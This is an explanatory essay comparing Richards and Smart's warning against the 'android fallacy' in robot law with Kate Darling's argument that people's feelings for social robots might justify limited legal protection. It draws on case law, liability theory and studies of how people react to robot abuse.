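# William D. Smart and Kate Darling on anthropomorphism and the law of robots

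## What is the android fallacy, and why do Richards and Smart want the law to avoid it?

We Robot is a yearly conference where lawyers, engineers and policy researchers discuss robots. It first met at the University of Miami School of Law on 21 and 22 April 2012, and the programme of We Robot (2012) lists two papers on the opening day about how people see robots. Neil Richards, a law professor who writes on privacy and the internet, and William D. Smart, a roboticist, gave the first talk. Both then worked at Washington University in St. Louis. Smart, now a professor in Oregon, studies among other things how robots could serve as personal assistants for people with severe motor disabilities, according to Oregon State University's *Bill Smart*. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, spoke on the first afternoon of the conference, on a panel about social issues in robotics. Both papers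 appeared again in 2016 as chapters of *Robot Law*, which Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr edited.

Both papers start from anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human or lifelike qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to things that are not human. Robots prompt this habit, most of all social robots, which are physical robots designed to interact with people through social cues such as faces, voices and gestures. Darling asked whether people's feelings for social robots might one day justify giving the robots some limited legal protection. Richards and Smart thought that lawmakers who anthropomorphize robots will write bad law.

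### What a robot is, and what lawyers compare it to

Richards and Smart (2016) begin *How should the law think about robots?* by defining a robot, in short, as a "non-biological autonomous agent". Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the paper in 2014 for the online law journal Jotwell, quoted their longer definition, under which a robot is something people have built that "displays both physical and mental agency" without being biologically alive.

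Physical agency means that the machine can act on the world, so a program on a laptop does not qualify. Smart told the Miami audience, "My iPad can't stab me in my bed", as Wendy Grossman reported in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*. Mental agency means that the machine seems to choose what to do next, which rules out a hammer. The last condition rules out people and animals. That leaves the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, the arms that assemble cars, and the self-driving cars that Google was then testing.

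The word "displays" matters because a machine can display mental agency without having a mind. Richards and Smart need this distinction because they spend most of what follows warning against assuming that a machine that displays mental agency really has it.

Richards and Smart next claim that a judge who faces a device no statute mentions will usually ask what familiar thing it resembles, then apply the rules for that thing. The familiar thing is a legal metaphor. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo gives the example of a judge who sees an email as a letter and so protects it from police searches more strongly than a judge who sees it as a postcard. Richards and Smart drew the lesson from cyberlaw, the law of the internet and digital technology, which by 2012 included nearly two decades of such choices. They worked through an older example, which concerns the telephone.

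The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The National Constitution Center's *Olmstead v. United States* recounts how, during Prohibition, federal agents suspected Roy Olmstead of running an illegal liquor business and tapped the telephone lines to its office without a warrant. The question was whether the tap counted as a search.

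In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the defence asked the U.S. Supreme Court to treat telephone calls like sealed letters in the mail, which an earlier case had brought under the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, refused. He reasoned that the government runs the post and forbids anyone else to carry letters, but takes no such care of telephone messages, and that a letter is a physical thing an agent can seize. Taft compared the telephone wires to roads, saying they were no more part of Olmstead's house or office than "the highways along which they are stretched". He also argued that someone who installs a telephone means to project their voice to people outside. Because the agents who tapped the wires had not entered or taken anything, the Court found that there had been no search and upheld the convictions.

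Thirty-nine years later, the same court faced the problem again in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles to listen to and record Charles Katz as he phoned betting information to Miami and Boston. No agent had entered the booth, so on Taft's reasoning Katz should have lost, but the Court ruled for him. Justice Potter Stewart wrote, in a passage that the National Constitution Center excerpts, that the Amendment "protects people, not places". The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass and Katz was in plain view. Stewart answered that Katz had gone in to shut out "the uninvited ear", not the intruding eye.

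The telephone had changed very little between the two decisions, but the justices had changed their minds about which facts counted. A judge who thinks of a telephone wire as a highway asks whether an agent entered the house, while a judge who thinks of a call as a talk behind a closed door asks whether the speaker tried to keep others from hearing.

Richards and Smart use *Olmstead* to show that the choice of metaphor settles the path the law will take, which slightly overstates the metaphor's influence. Taft also relied on the wording of the Amendment, which lists material things, and on a line of cases in which officers had physically carried something off. A court that had never thought of highways could have reached the same result. Still, the older view of a search as a physical intrusion has survived. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) explains that American courts now recite two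 tests for a search: the privacy test from *Katz*, and a property test from *United States v. Jones*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2012, three months before the Miami conference. The article argues that the *Jones* test depends on physical intrusion, which was Taft's question, and reports that lower courts cannot say how the two tests relate. That confusion is at least as strong a reason as *Olmstead* to worry about lawyers choosing a bad metaphor for robots.

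The paper offers few answers about robot law. Burkert noted that, apart from mentioning a 2011 Nevada regulation on self-driving cars, it neither discusses nor lists particular legal problems. Burkert considered this a strength. Richards and Smart examined the choice of metaphor before anyone had made it.

### Two beliefs under one name

Richards and Smart want lawmakers to reject the metaphor of a robot as a person more than any other. They call this mistake the android fallacy. It combines the belief that a robot is a kind of person with the belief that a human shape makes some robots meaningfully different from others.

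A person can hold either belief without the other. Darling told the Miami audience about people who thought it "cruel" to send a six-legged mine-clearing robot back to work after it had lost a leg or two. They attributed feelings to the robot even though it looked like a large insect rather than a person. Conversely, a legislator might know that no robot feels anything and still write a special licensing rule for robots with faces.

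Roboticists themselves encourage the belief that robots are like people. An extract from the paper, which opens the Slashdot thread *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, describes laboratories where researchers call cameras "eyes" and say that a robot is "scared" of obstacles or needs to "think" about its next move. Engineers know this is shorthand, but legislators don't. Richards and Smart call projecting human qualities onto robots "dangerous when trying to design legislation for robots".

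Richards and Smart object to the belief about humanoid shape because it leads to laws about a robot's form when the laws should be about its function. Suppose a hospital buys two robots to carry medicine between wards. They have the same motors, sensors and software, but one has a moulded head and shoulders and the other is a cabinet on wheels. Either can deliver the wrong drug or run over a foot, and for the same reasons, but a safety rule for humanoid robots would cover only the one with the head and shoulders.

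This is largely right, but a machine's shape sometimes changes what it does. *Social Robots and Society* distinguishes robots such as NAO and Pepper, which have stylised human bodies, from robots such as Erica, which imitate the human body in extremely realistic detail. A visitor might mistake Erica for a human receptionist but would never mistake the cabinet for one, and a patient may well tell a robot with a friendly face things that they would never tell the cabinet. Richards and Smart could reply that an effect on people is one more function, and that the law should address that effect directly. The reply works, but it concedes that a robot's shape can matter to the law through its effect on people. Designers give social robots faces because of that effect, and Darling's case for protection begins from it.

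Richards and Smart fear, in Burkert's summary, that the more a robot looks and behaves like a human being, the more people will be inclined to credit it with free will and the less responsibility its designers will bear. This could happen through the ordinary law of negligence. An injured person who sues has to connect the injury to somebody's careless conduct, and someone else's free and deliberate act can break that connection. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not normally liable for a stabbing. If a court came to see a robot as having chosen to do the damage, the manufacturer could escape liability in the same way. The robot has no money and nothing to fear from a judgment, so the victim would have no one worth suing.

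Smart told the Miami audience that robots, however sophisticated and autonomous, "are always going to be toasters", and that the safest way to think of one was as "a really, really fancy hammer". These replacement metaphors suggest different defendants, because people would usually blame a broken window on whoever swung the hammer, but a kitchen fire on the company that made the toaster. The toaster is the better comparison for a machine that moves about with nobody holding it, and it also fits better with the worry about designers escaping blame.

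In September 2014 the pair took the argument to the engineers, at a workshop on robotics and its social impacts. Smart and Richards (2015), in *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, told roboticists that people without their technical knowledge would write the laws, and that those people's idea of a robot would come largely from how roboticists talk. Smart has kept at this. Grimm, Smart and colleagues, in *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robots*, a later research project, observe that experts in law and policy do not know robotics, and that technical people make the problem worse when they compare robots to humans to help a lay audience along. (Smart has also surveyed We Robot's own participants.)

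### Does the argument need determinism?

In the workshop paper's blunter version, people commit the fallacy whenever they take robots for something more than "deterministic machines", however sophisticated. A machine is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. On this view, robots have no free will.

Richards and Smart say robots seem wayward because a robot "will never see exactly the same input twice". A change of half a degree in temperature or a slight shift in the lighting makes no difference to a person in the room, but it changes the input from the robot's sensors. Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch a cup from the same table at ten o'clock and again at eleven. The sun has moved, so the numbers from the camera are slightly different. One of them crosses a threshold in the program, and the robot goes round the table the other way. A person watching sees no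 change in the room and concludes that the robot changed its mind.

Readers on Slashdot immediately challenged the claim that robots are deterministic. One listed things that stop real machines from repeating themselves, such as fluctuating power supplies, radio interference and cosmic rays. The claim is easy to defend by counting all of those as inputs, but by that standard a human brain may well be deterministic too, so determinism might not distinguish robots from people. Another reader made this point by copying out the passage with "person" in place of "robot", and it reads just as well.

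Learned models expose the same weakness. Many robots now run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. This does not strictly refute Richards and Smart. Once training stops, a network is a fixed calculation, and where engineers add a random draw to choose between actions, they can usually record and replay it. But learning removes most of the reassurance that determinism seemed to offer. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) compare a household thermostat, which engineers can model with three parameters, with a modern image-recognition network, which has millions. Turning the thermostat up a little makes the heating come on a little. With a network in charge, they write, nobody can predict the effect of a small change without having seen that exact change before. They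 put this strongly, since networks often do respond smoothly, but no one can guarantee that they will.

The warning about responsibility does not depend on the claim about determinism, because whether a thing is deterministic and whether it can bear blame are separate questions. Suppose an engineer wires a Geiger counter into a delivery robot, so that radioactive decay picks its route. That robot is not deterministic by any definition, but nobody would say that it had acquired free will, and its maker would look more to blame for releasing a machine that steers by chance. Likewise, courts would not stop holding people responsible if neuroscientists showed that brains are deterministic.

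The argument depends on two other claims. One is that particular people decided to build the robot, train it, sell it and switch it on, and could have done those things more carefully. This is still true of robots that use learned models. The other is that the robot has no grasp of reasons that would make it sensible to blame it. That claim is about the machines of a given time, and better machines could overturn it. The wording of the extract on Slashdot, that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools", allows for this, but Smart's "always" in Miami does not.

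### Smart's later work on fault

Smart qualifies this position in a later article with Cindy Grimm, a roboticist at Oregon State, and Woodrow Hartzog, then a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University. They repeat almost word for word the old claim that software is deterministic and always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But they no longer treat this as decisive, and immediately add that several programs running in parallel, a stream of sensor data and people's mistaken assumptions combine to make most robots unpredictable in the real world.

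Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea. In early 2015, it sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The robot presumably did not register hair as an obstacle. Its designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats, a practice less common in Europe and the Americas. The woman may have assumed that the robot would go round her.

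Unpredictability is a legal problem because fault usually means failing to guard against a foreseeable harm. A developer who honestly could not foresee what the robot would do has the start of a defence, even if nobody in court mistakes the robot for a person. Designers could therefore escape responsibility, as Richards and Smart feared in 2012, simply because the machine is complicated. Their original argument does not solve this problem, because a defendant can agree that the robot is only a tool and still say that no one could have known what it would do.

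Smart, Grimm and Hartzog base fault on how thoroughly developers test a robot and what they tell other people about its limits, because developers can control these things but cannot fully control what the robot does. They distinguish developers, who make the underlying technology, from procurers, who assemble it into a product for some purpose, and from end users. They describe four ways in which these people can fail one another. The crash that killed Joshua Brown in May 2016, when the sensors of a Tesla on autopilot misclassified a truck as a cloud, illustrates all four.

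| Failure | What goes wrong | In a crash like Brown's |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The sensors misidentify something in the world | The system takes a truck for a cloud |
| Semantic | Software does not capture what people meant | "Detect everything you might run into" becomes something narrower |
| Testing | Nobody ran the test that mattered | No trial with white objects lit from behind |
| Warning | Nobody told the user about a known limit | No notice that the sensors fail when the sun is in certain positions |

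Under this scheme, anyone who says "we could not have predicted it" can be asked whether they tested for it and whether they told anyone what they had not tested. Only the "unknown unknowns," as Smart and colleagues call them, remain unforeseeable. A user may also be at fault for taking a robot into conditions the seller clearly warned against, provided a person could reasonably follow the warning. If no warning would work, the seller has to redesign the product. Smart and colleagues put drivers who must suddenly take over from a self-driving car in this category, because people stop paying attention once the car is driving.

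In some settings, they find a compelling case for strict liability, under which the producer pays whether or not anyone was careless. They offer their scheme for courts that prefer to look for fault, and they admit that nobody has yet worked out which tests matter most or what should count as failing them.

Smart still concludes, as he did in 2012, that a robot cannot be at fault and that every duty falls on a human being or a company. He used to base this on how software works, and now bases it on what developers are able to do. The newer argument is better because it holds up however strangely a trained network behaves.

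*An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2018), the forerunner of the fault article, gives anthropomorphism a different role. It names the mismatch between people's mental models and a machine's sensors as one of two basic problems with autonomous systems. People expect a robot to notice what a person would notice, and to fail where a person would fail. A driver thinks the car "knows" when to slow down, but the car relies on a sensor that times reflections from whatever is in front, and a glass surface can defeat it. In 2012 the people who had to be talked out of this habit were lawmakers, but by 2021 they included anyone who buys a car, and the seller had the duty to correct them.

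Even people who warn against anthropomorphizing robots find it hard to avoid. Smart and colleagues explain that a vision system could label an apple as a person in a red shirt, because its input for both may be a blob of red pixels. They write that the label would baffle a human but "makes perfect sense to the autonomous system".

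## Why does Darling think that feelings for robots could justify legal protection?

Knowing how a machine works does not stop people from treating it as though it were alive. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) gives the example of people who owned an AIBO, a robot dog that Sony developed in the 1990s. They knew it was a machine, yet some took it out of the room before they undressed, and some felt guilty about putting it back in its box. Students at the MIT Media Lab would put up a curtain between themselves and the robot Kismet because its expressive face distracted them. Cynthia Breazeal, who built Kismet, felt "a sharp sense of loss" when she finished her dissertation and had to part with the robot.

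Darling agrees with Richards and Smart about the machines themselves, so she does not commit the android fallacy. She thought the robots of 2012 were far less complex than animals, and, like Smart, she compares them with toasters. She thinks that people bond with a social robot because they perceive it differently from a toaster, and that lawmakers may one day have to take that difference in perception seriously.

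People can pity a robot even when nobody designed it to be pitied. Darling's example in Miami was a six-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. The colonel in charge stopped the test when the burnt machine was dragging itself along on its last leg, and called the test inhumane. Darling expects people to feel much more pity for social robots, whose designers can aim for it. She draws here on Sherry Turkle, a psychologist who studies how people relate to machines. A child who comforts a doll is pretending and can stop at will, but a child has less choice about responding to a robot that demands attention.

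### The comparison with animals

Darling thinks that people's attachment to certain animals explains the pattern of animal cruelty laws better than the animals' capacity to feel pain, which is the reason most people would give. Americans have pushed through bans on slaughtering horses for meat, though no biological difference between horses and cows would justify treating them differently, and many Europeans eat both. Early campaigns to save the whales drew little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song. Darling suggests that even when someone holds a kitten up by the tail, onlookers may object partly because they can't bear to watch something that looks like suffering.

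Darling reasons that if people already protect some animals because they relate to them, they may someday want to protect social robots "regardless of their capacities". This protection would be indirect, meaning that the law protects a thing for the sake of people's feelings or conduct, not because the thing can be harmed.

Darling's examples give her argument only limited support, because horses, whales and kittens can all suffer. Attachment may only determine which creatures that can suffer get extra protection. Whale song may also have worked partly as evidence, by persuading people that whales had richer lives than they had supposed. Darling concedes that many people will draw the line at protecting something that feels nothing. Laws against desecrating graves and corpses might have supported her argument better, because they protect things that cannot suffer, largely for the sake of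 the living.

### Three reasons for a law

Darling's proposal is heavily conditional. In her paper's abstract, she says only that she will explore whether the emotions people project onto robots "could lead to" limited protections modelled on animal abuse laws. She first assumes that the public has asked for such a law, then gives lawmakers three reasons to consider it.

One reason is public sentiment, which Darling discusses in a passage of the conference paper reproduced in *Silicon Rights* (2012), a law blog post. She argues that if law is a social contract, a set of rules that most people agree on, then a widespread wish to protect robots should count like any other. Some people think law should improve the public's preferences and not merely follow them. Darling's practical reply is that when legislators ignore strong feelings, people grow discontented and may take "justice" into their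 own hands.

Another reason comes from Immanuel Kant. He held that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the humane feelings he owes to other people. Someone who is cruel to animals, Kant wrote, "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Darling says the same logic extends to robotic companions.

She also worries about children. A parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet wants both to protect an expensive toy and to keep the child from learning to kick the cat. The parent can manage this at home, but a general law would also apply on the playground, where older children might "torture" a robot like the one a small child loves.

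These reasons would justify different laws. Suppose a man beats his robot dog in a locked garage. No child sees him, and nobody is upset because nobody knows, so the Kantian worry is the only reason to stop him. If he posts a video, all three reasons apply. A legislature acting on sentiment or concern for children could therefore restrict what people do to robots in public but not in private.

### What Darling thinks would be hard

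Darling raises most of the practical objections herself. A statute would need to define a social robot, which she tentatively describes as a physical object with some autonomy, designed specifically to interact socially with humans. This definition excludes the mine-clearing robot that the colonel pitied, because it wasn't designed for social interaction, and she admits that it may also be too broad.

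Lawmakers would also have to define mistreatment, and even a robot's death. Darling expects animal law to settle many of these cases, but some would be awkward. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of its engineers kicking Spot, a doglike robot, to show how well it kept its balance. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an extract from her later book, Darling (2021) recalls that roboticists admired the recovery, while the kick dismayed many other viewers. A law based on those viewers' feelings would need an exemption for testing.

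Legal protection would also have drawbacks, since it would limit what owners may do with robots they have paid for, and the state would have to enforce it. Darling thinks it could discourage research and investment, or encourage them by raising the market value of social robots and speeding up their sale. She counts faster sales as a possible harm, because companies can exploit people's emotional bonds with the machines, and because some critics fear a society that no longer tells real from fake.

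Several participants in a recent study made a blunter objection. One of them wrote, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." This is true when someone attacks another person's robot, which probably covers most attacks on playgrounds and in the street. But property law does not stop owners from destroying their own robots or toys. Darling mentions a short-lived fashion for videos in which people set fire to Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy. Animal cruelty laws do bind owners, and a robot law modelled on them would matter mainly where it limited property rights by forbidding owners to do things they are now free to do.

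### Do people feel strongly enough to want a law?

Darling's best-known evidence is a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) reported it soon afterwards. About 30 people, in five groups, each received a Pleo, a toy dinosaur that whimpers when someone holds it up by the tail. They named the robots and dressed them up for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, the organisers asked them to tie up the robots and later to hit them as punishment. Nobody would do more than tap them. One woman took out her robot's batteries and explained, a little sheepishly, that she wanted to spare it the pain.

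The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everyone refused to use them. Darling and Gassert offered to spare any group's robot if one of its members would smash another group's. A woman agreed, but stopped mid-swing and couldn't go through with it. One man finally struck his own group's Pleo with the hatchet, but only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five robots.

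Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, the participants could see one another, and they had just spent most of an hour growing fond of the robots. Zuckerman reports in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics* that when she described the workshop in a talk at Harvard, a lawyer in the audience objected that she could have got the same result with stuffed animals. Darling answered with Turkle's finding that children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. The radio programme Radiolab ran a small related test, in which its hosts asked six children of about seven or eight to hold three things upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. The children put a live hamster down after about eight seconds and a Furby, a talking toy that says it is scared, after about a minute. They held a Barbie doll until their arms got tired, at about five minutes. A test with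 six children proves very little, but the Furby's complaints seem to have affected how long they held it.

In a larger study, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's shape affects how people react to its abuse. They recruited 201 people online and showed each person one of three videos, chosen at random and about 35 seconds long. The viewers then rated their own feelings, while software analyzed their facial expressions through their webcams.

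| Robot in the video | What people did to it | Mean anger | Mean guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | Broke off its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged robot | Kicked and pushed it over | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Viewers were clearly angrier about the abuse of the two humanlike robots than about that of the spider, and their anger hardly differed between the two. But the videos also showed different kinds of abuse, so the study cannot isolate the effect of shape. Viewers may have been reacting to people who behaved like bullies. The spider was damaged most, but many viewers thought it was being dismembered to test how well it could walk. The colonel found it unbearable to watch much the same thing happen to a six-legged robot, but he was there in person and the robot was still carrying out its task.

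The paper also describes its third robot inconsistently, as fully humanoid in the method and as four-legged and "animal-like" in the account of what participants wrote. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which apparently uses the same participants, identifies the robot as the Unitree G1, a humanoid. Viewers who compared its treatment to the torture of an animal were therefore not responding to an animal's shape, contrary to the earlier paper.

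Participants in the follow-up also gave their views on what the law should do. Most of those who saw the spider rejected special protection. Among the more traditionally minded half of the sample, about 40% of those who saw a humanlike robot favoured some kind of legal protection and 60% opposed it. Participants with more progressive moral views were angrier on the robots' behalf but tended to support a law only if, for example, robots became sentient or lived in homes as family members.

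Darling had met the same reluctance in Geneva. Right after the moment of silence for the broken Pleo, she asked the group whether the law should protect robots from abuse, and most of them said this would be ridiculous. She compares them to people in the early days of the animal rights movement, who agreed that cruelty felt wrong but thought a law would go too far. Attitudes to robots may turn out to change in the same way. But her argument from sentiment starts from a public demand for legislation, and so far people have only felt discomfort at seeing a robot abused.

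Even with that demand, sentiment would be an erratic basis for law. In the Harvard talk, Darling described a woman who had asked whether she was a bad person for having no problem with torturing a robot. Darling said yes. A man in the audience then confessed that he had spent much of his teens blowing up Furbies in the woods, and Darling excused him because Furbies are annoying. She was joking, but a law based on affection would be inconsistent in the same way, because it would protect the robots that people happen to like. Darling acknowledges that one might want law to rest on morally consistent criteria instead.

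### Does cruelty to robots make people crueller?

The Kantian argument applies whether or not anyone likes the robot. The philosopher Tobias Flattery defends it most fully in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023). His version has two premises. Regularly treating lifelike robots badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly, and people ought to avoid anything that has that effect.

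Critics often object that animals suffer and robots don't. Flattery replies that this misses Kant's point. Kant did not think that anyone owed the dog anything, even though it could suffer. He was concerned with what happens to the man who ignores its cries. A better objection, from the philosopher Paula Sweeney, is that people believe a dog's pain is real and a robot's is not, so a habit of smashing robots need not become a habit of hurting things that feel. Flattery answers that such beliefs have little effect on people's moral reactions. The participants in Geneva winced even though they knew that a Pleo felt nothing.

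This reply shows that robots can evoke people's sympathy, but Flattery also has to show that overriding sympathy for a robot weakens sympathy for people. Surgeons learn to suppress their horror at cutting into a body without becoming cruel to their families. People who kick robots might likewise treat other people no worse, and only evidence about their later behaviour could settle the question.

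Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and none seems to have appeared since. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, reviewed the related question of insults to voice assistants and found little evidence that the behaviour carries over to how people treat each other. They add that nobody knows how common the insults are, because the companies do not release users' conversations. They call for controlled experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

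The closest experiments use software rather than physical robots. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Every participant played against a simple program, but some were told their partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Each participant then played with a new, real person. In the first of the two experiments, being told that the first partner was a bot roughly halved the odds that a participant would cooperate with the second. This is good evidence that dealings with machines can affect how people treat one another shortly afterwards. But the game involved no cruelty, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how each participant had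 behaved towards the first partner, so it does not seem to come from a bad habit carried over from the first game.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) comes closer to studying cruelty. Its participants worked with ChatGPT and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work wrote more negative emails (mean negative emotion score 2.21) than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (1.38). Because this compares blame with praise, the difference may be due as much to praise making people gentler as to blame making them harsher. The experiment also measured only a single email, and scolding someone is much less serious than violence.

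Flattery relies more on research about animals, which finds that people who abuse animals are more often violent towards humans as well. Darling takes this connection seriously but notes that animal abuse may only be a sign of such violence, with the same callousness causing both. Banning robot abuse would prevent some violence if the abuse makes people violent, but not if it only reveals who is violent already. Even then, officials might use it as a warning sign, as many American states do when a report of animal abuse prompts a check on the children in the household.

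Abusing robots could make people treat each other better or worse. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts "relief", in which people who vent their anger on a machine have less left for other people, with "practice", in which they get better at venting, and judges practice more likely on the evidence so far. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes work by the marketing researchers Kim and McGill, who found that people who see AI as humanlike can come to see humans as more like machines, and so as less deserving of care. If that holds for robots, a law that encouraged people to treat robots as if they had feelings could cause some of the harm that the Kantian argument is meant to prevent.

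Darling wants rules that follow evidence, but she doubts that research will fully settle this question, and she suspects that legislators will follow their emotions whatever it finds. Her worry about children depends less on the missing evidence, because small children really are unsure whether robots feel pain. It can also be addressed by simpler means than a law. When parents complained that voice assistants were teaching children to give orders rudely, Google and Amazon added optional features that encourage children to say "please".

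Flattery's own reservation is that if lifelike robots put people's morals at risk, a law to protect the robots is a roundabout way of dealing with a danger that manufacturers chose to create. Anyone who accepts the Kantian argument should first want companies to make robots that look and act less as if they could feel, and should turn to legal protection only for robots that are worth the risk. He accepts that some will be, for example in health care. Paro, the robot seal that Darling describes in nursing homes, is a plausible case, because most of the patients who work with it treat it as if it were alive.

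## Do the two views conflict?

Richards and Smart worried mostly about robots that injure people, and Darling about people who attack robots. The same robot can be involved in both. Suppose a man owns a robot dog the size of a Labrador, which whimpers when someone hits it. He loses his temper and kicks it in front of a neighbour's small child. A week later the robot runs into the hall, knocks a visitor down and breaks her wrist. The owner tells his insurer that the dog "got excited".

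### The kick and the fall

Richards and Smart would want the court to ignore the excitement. The visitor's claim depends on what people did, such as whether the company tested the robot in narrow hallways and what it told buyers about them. The child's mother might suspect that the kick had made the robot vicious, as it might a real dog. That would be the android fallacy, but it would be sensible to ask whether the kick knocked a sensor out of line. If it did, the owner shares the blame for switching the robot on again.

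Darling's 2012 proposal doesn't help the visitor, because it covers what the law might do for robots and not who pays when a robot does harm. It also doesn't stop the visitor from suing the manufacturer, since Darling agrees with Richards and Smart that the robot is a machine.

Richards and Smart have little to add about the kick. If the robot is a tool, the man has damaged his own property and the whimper is a sound effect. Darling thinks legislators might still have reason to forbid the kick, for the child's sake or because enough voters object to it. A court could therefore fine the owner for the kick and order the manufacturer to pay for the wrist injury, and neither decision would require the robot to have a mind.

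Richards and Smart could still object that one decision would affect the other. A statute against "cruelty" to robots would lead judges to think of a robot dog as a victim, and they may then find it easier to think of it as a culprit. This is a guess about how judges think, and experience with real dogs counts against it. Cruelty to dogs has long been a crime, yet owners still cannot defeat a claim by blaming the dog.

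The objection has more force against legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name, as humans and companies do. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on AI and legal personality, cites the android fallacy against granting AI this status. It argues that most legal systems could already make an AI system a legal person, but that no legal system should do so, and that personality based on projection "would rest on illusion". Darling's proposal avoids this objection because under her law the robot dog would not own property, owe duties or have a claim against the man who kicked it.

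### May the law respond to appearances?

Suppose the man also kicks his robot shopping trolley, which has the same motors and software as the dog. Darling's law would cover the dog but not the trolley. Here the two views do conflict, because Richards and Smart reject the idea that a lifelike shape makes a meaningful difference. In the extract on Slashdot, they call legislation based on a robot's form instead of its function "a grave mistake".

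In a study by Yang and colleagues, one person who watched a video of robot abuse objected to legal protection for robots: "You wouldn't give protection to a toaster, would you?" Other participants thought a law might be worthwhile because it would stop people from getting used to cruelty, whatever the robot was.

Richards and Smart could accept that second argument if evidence showed that watching the kick made the child more likely to hurt a cat. They would find it much harder to accept a law that rested on sentiment alone, because they think people who feel for robots are making a mistake.

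Darling would deny that these people are mistaken. A fallacy involves a false belief, and the AIBO owners had none about their robot dogs. If the feeling doesn't depend on an error, lawmakers can't dismiss it by pointing out the facts. They would have to decide whether a strong dislike among people who understand the machine is a good enough reason to restrict what an owner does with it, and Darling thinks it might be.

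Designers have found that a robot's form matters even when they would prefer to ignore it. In his interview with Darling, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021), the philosopher Evan Selinger mentions Digit, a robot that climbs stairs and stacks boxes. Agility Robotics gave it no head because it didn't need one, and people found it unsettling. Their discomfort is a good reason for a company to add a head, but it would be a poor reason for a legislature to treat Digit differently from other machines that lift boxes.

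### "Who's Johnny?"

In *Who's Johnny?*, Darling (2015) asks when people should anthropomorphize robots at all, a question her earlier paper had mostly left open. She argues that the habit does harm in some uses and good in others. She presented the paper on 10 April 2015 at the first panel of that year's We Robot, with the roboticist Ken Goldberg as discussant, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015).

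In a proposal for the paper, written for another conference, Darling says that robots meant for companionship, teaching, motivation or therapy often work only because people bond with them. But with robots that dispose of bombs, search for survivors or assist in surgery, the same bond can be inefficient or even dangerous. A soldier who risks his life to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, for example, defeats the robot's purpose. Darling also worries that companies or governments could use this attachment to manipulate people or learn their secrets.

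Darling separates the good uses from the bad through framing. Framing is how someone presents a robot to people, for example with a name and a story or as a tool. A nursing home could introduce its robot seal by name, while an army could issue its bomb robot with a serial number.

This brings her closer to Richards and Smart, because she now agrees that people should sometimes discourage anthropomorphism. It also suggests a compromise in which a nurse can call the seal by its name while lawmakers treat it as a medical device, since Richards and Smart were trying to correct lawmakers, not patients with dementia. Darling's own proposal gives a reason to doubt that everyday and legal descriptions would stay separate, since she expects people's projections to affect "the analogies that drive use and regulation". Smart and Richards had told engineers much the same a few months earlier. But neither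 the proposal nor the paper's abstract mentions Richards or Smart, so the resemblance is no evidence of a direct exchange.

### The experiment with Frank

The paper's evidence comes from Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They recruited 101 people, aged 18 to 57, through university mailing lists. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and some then read a short text about it. The experimenter took out a hidden mallet, handed it to the participant and asked them to hit the toy. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated, and counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation measured.

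They split participants into six groups of 16 to 18, varying whether the toy moved around or stayed still and which of two stories, if either, participants read. One story introduced the toy as "Frank", who was friendly, liked to play and had a favourite colour. The other gave the toy no name or personality. It described "this object", which had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since.

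People who read about Frank hesitated for 5.44 seconds on average, and people who read the other story for 6.06 seconds, compared with 3.53 seconds for those who read nothing. Both differences from the group without a story only just reached statistical significance. Movement, which many roboticists expect to matter most, made no significant difference overall. The effect of the stories was clear only when the toy stayed still:

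| Average hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Toy stayed still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Toy moved | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

Darling and colleagues could not fully explain this. Some participants disliked insects, and the toy's scuttling may have put them off. Its simple movements may also have disappointed people who had just read about an adventurous robot.

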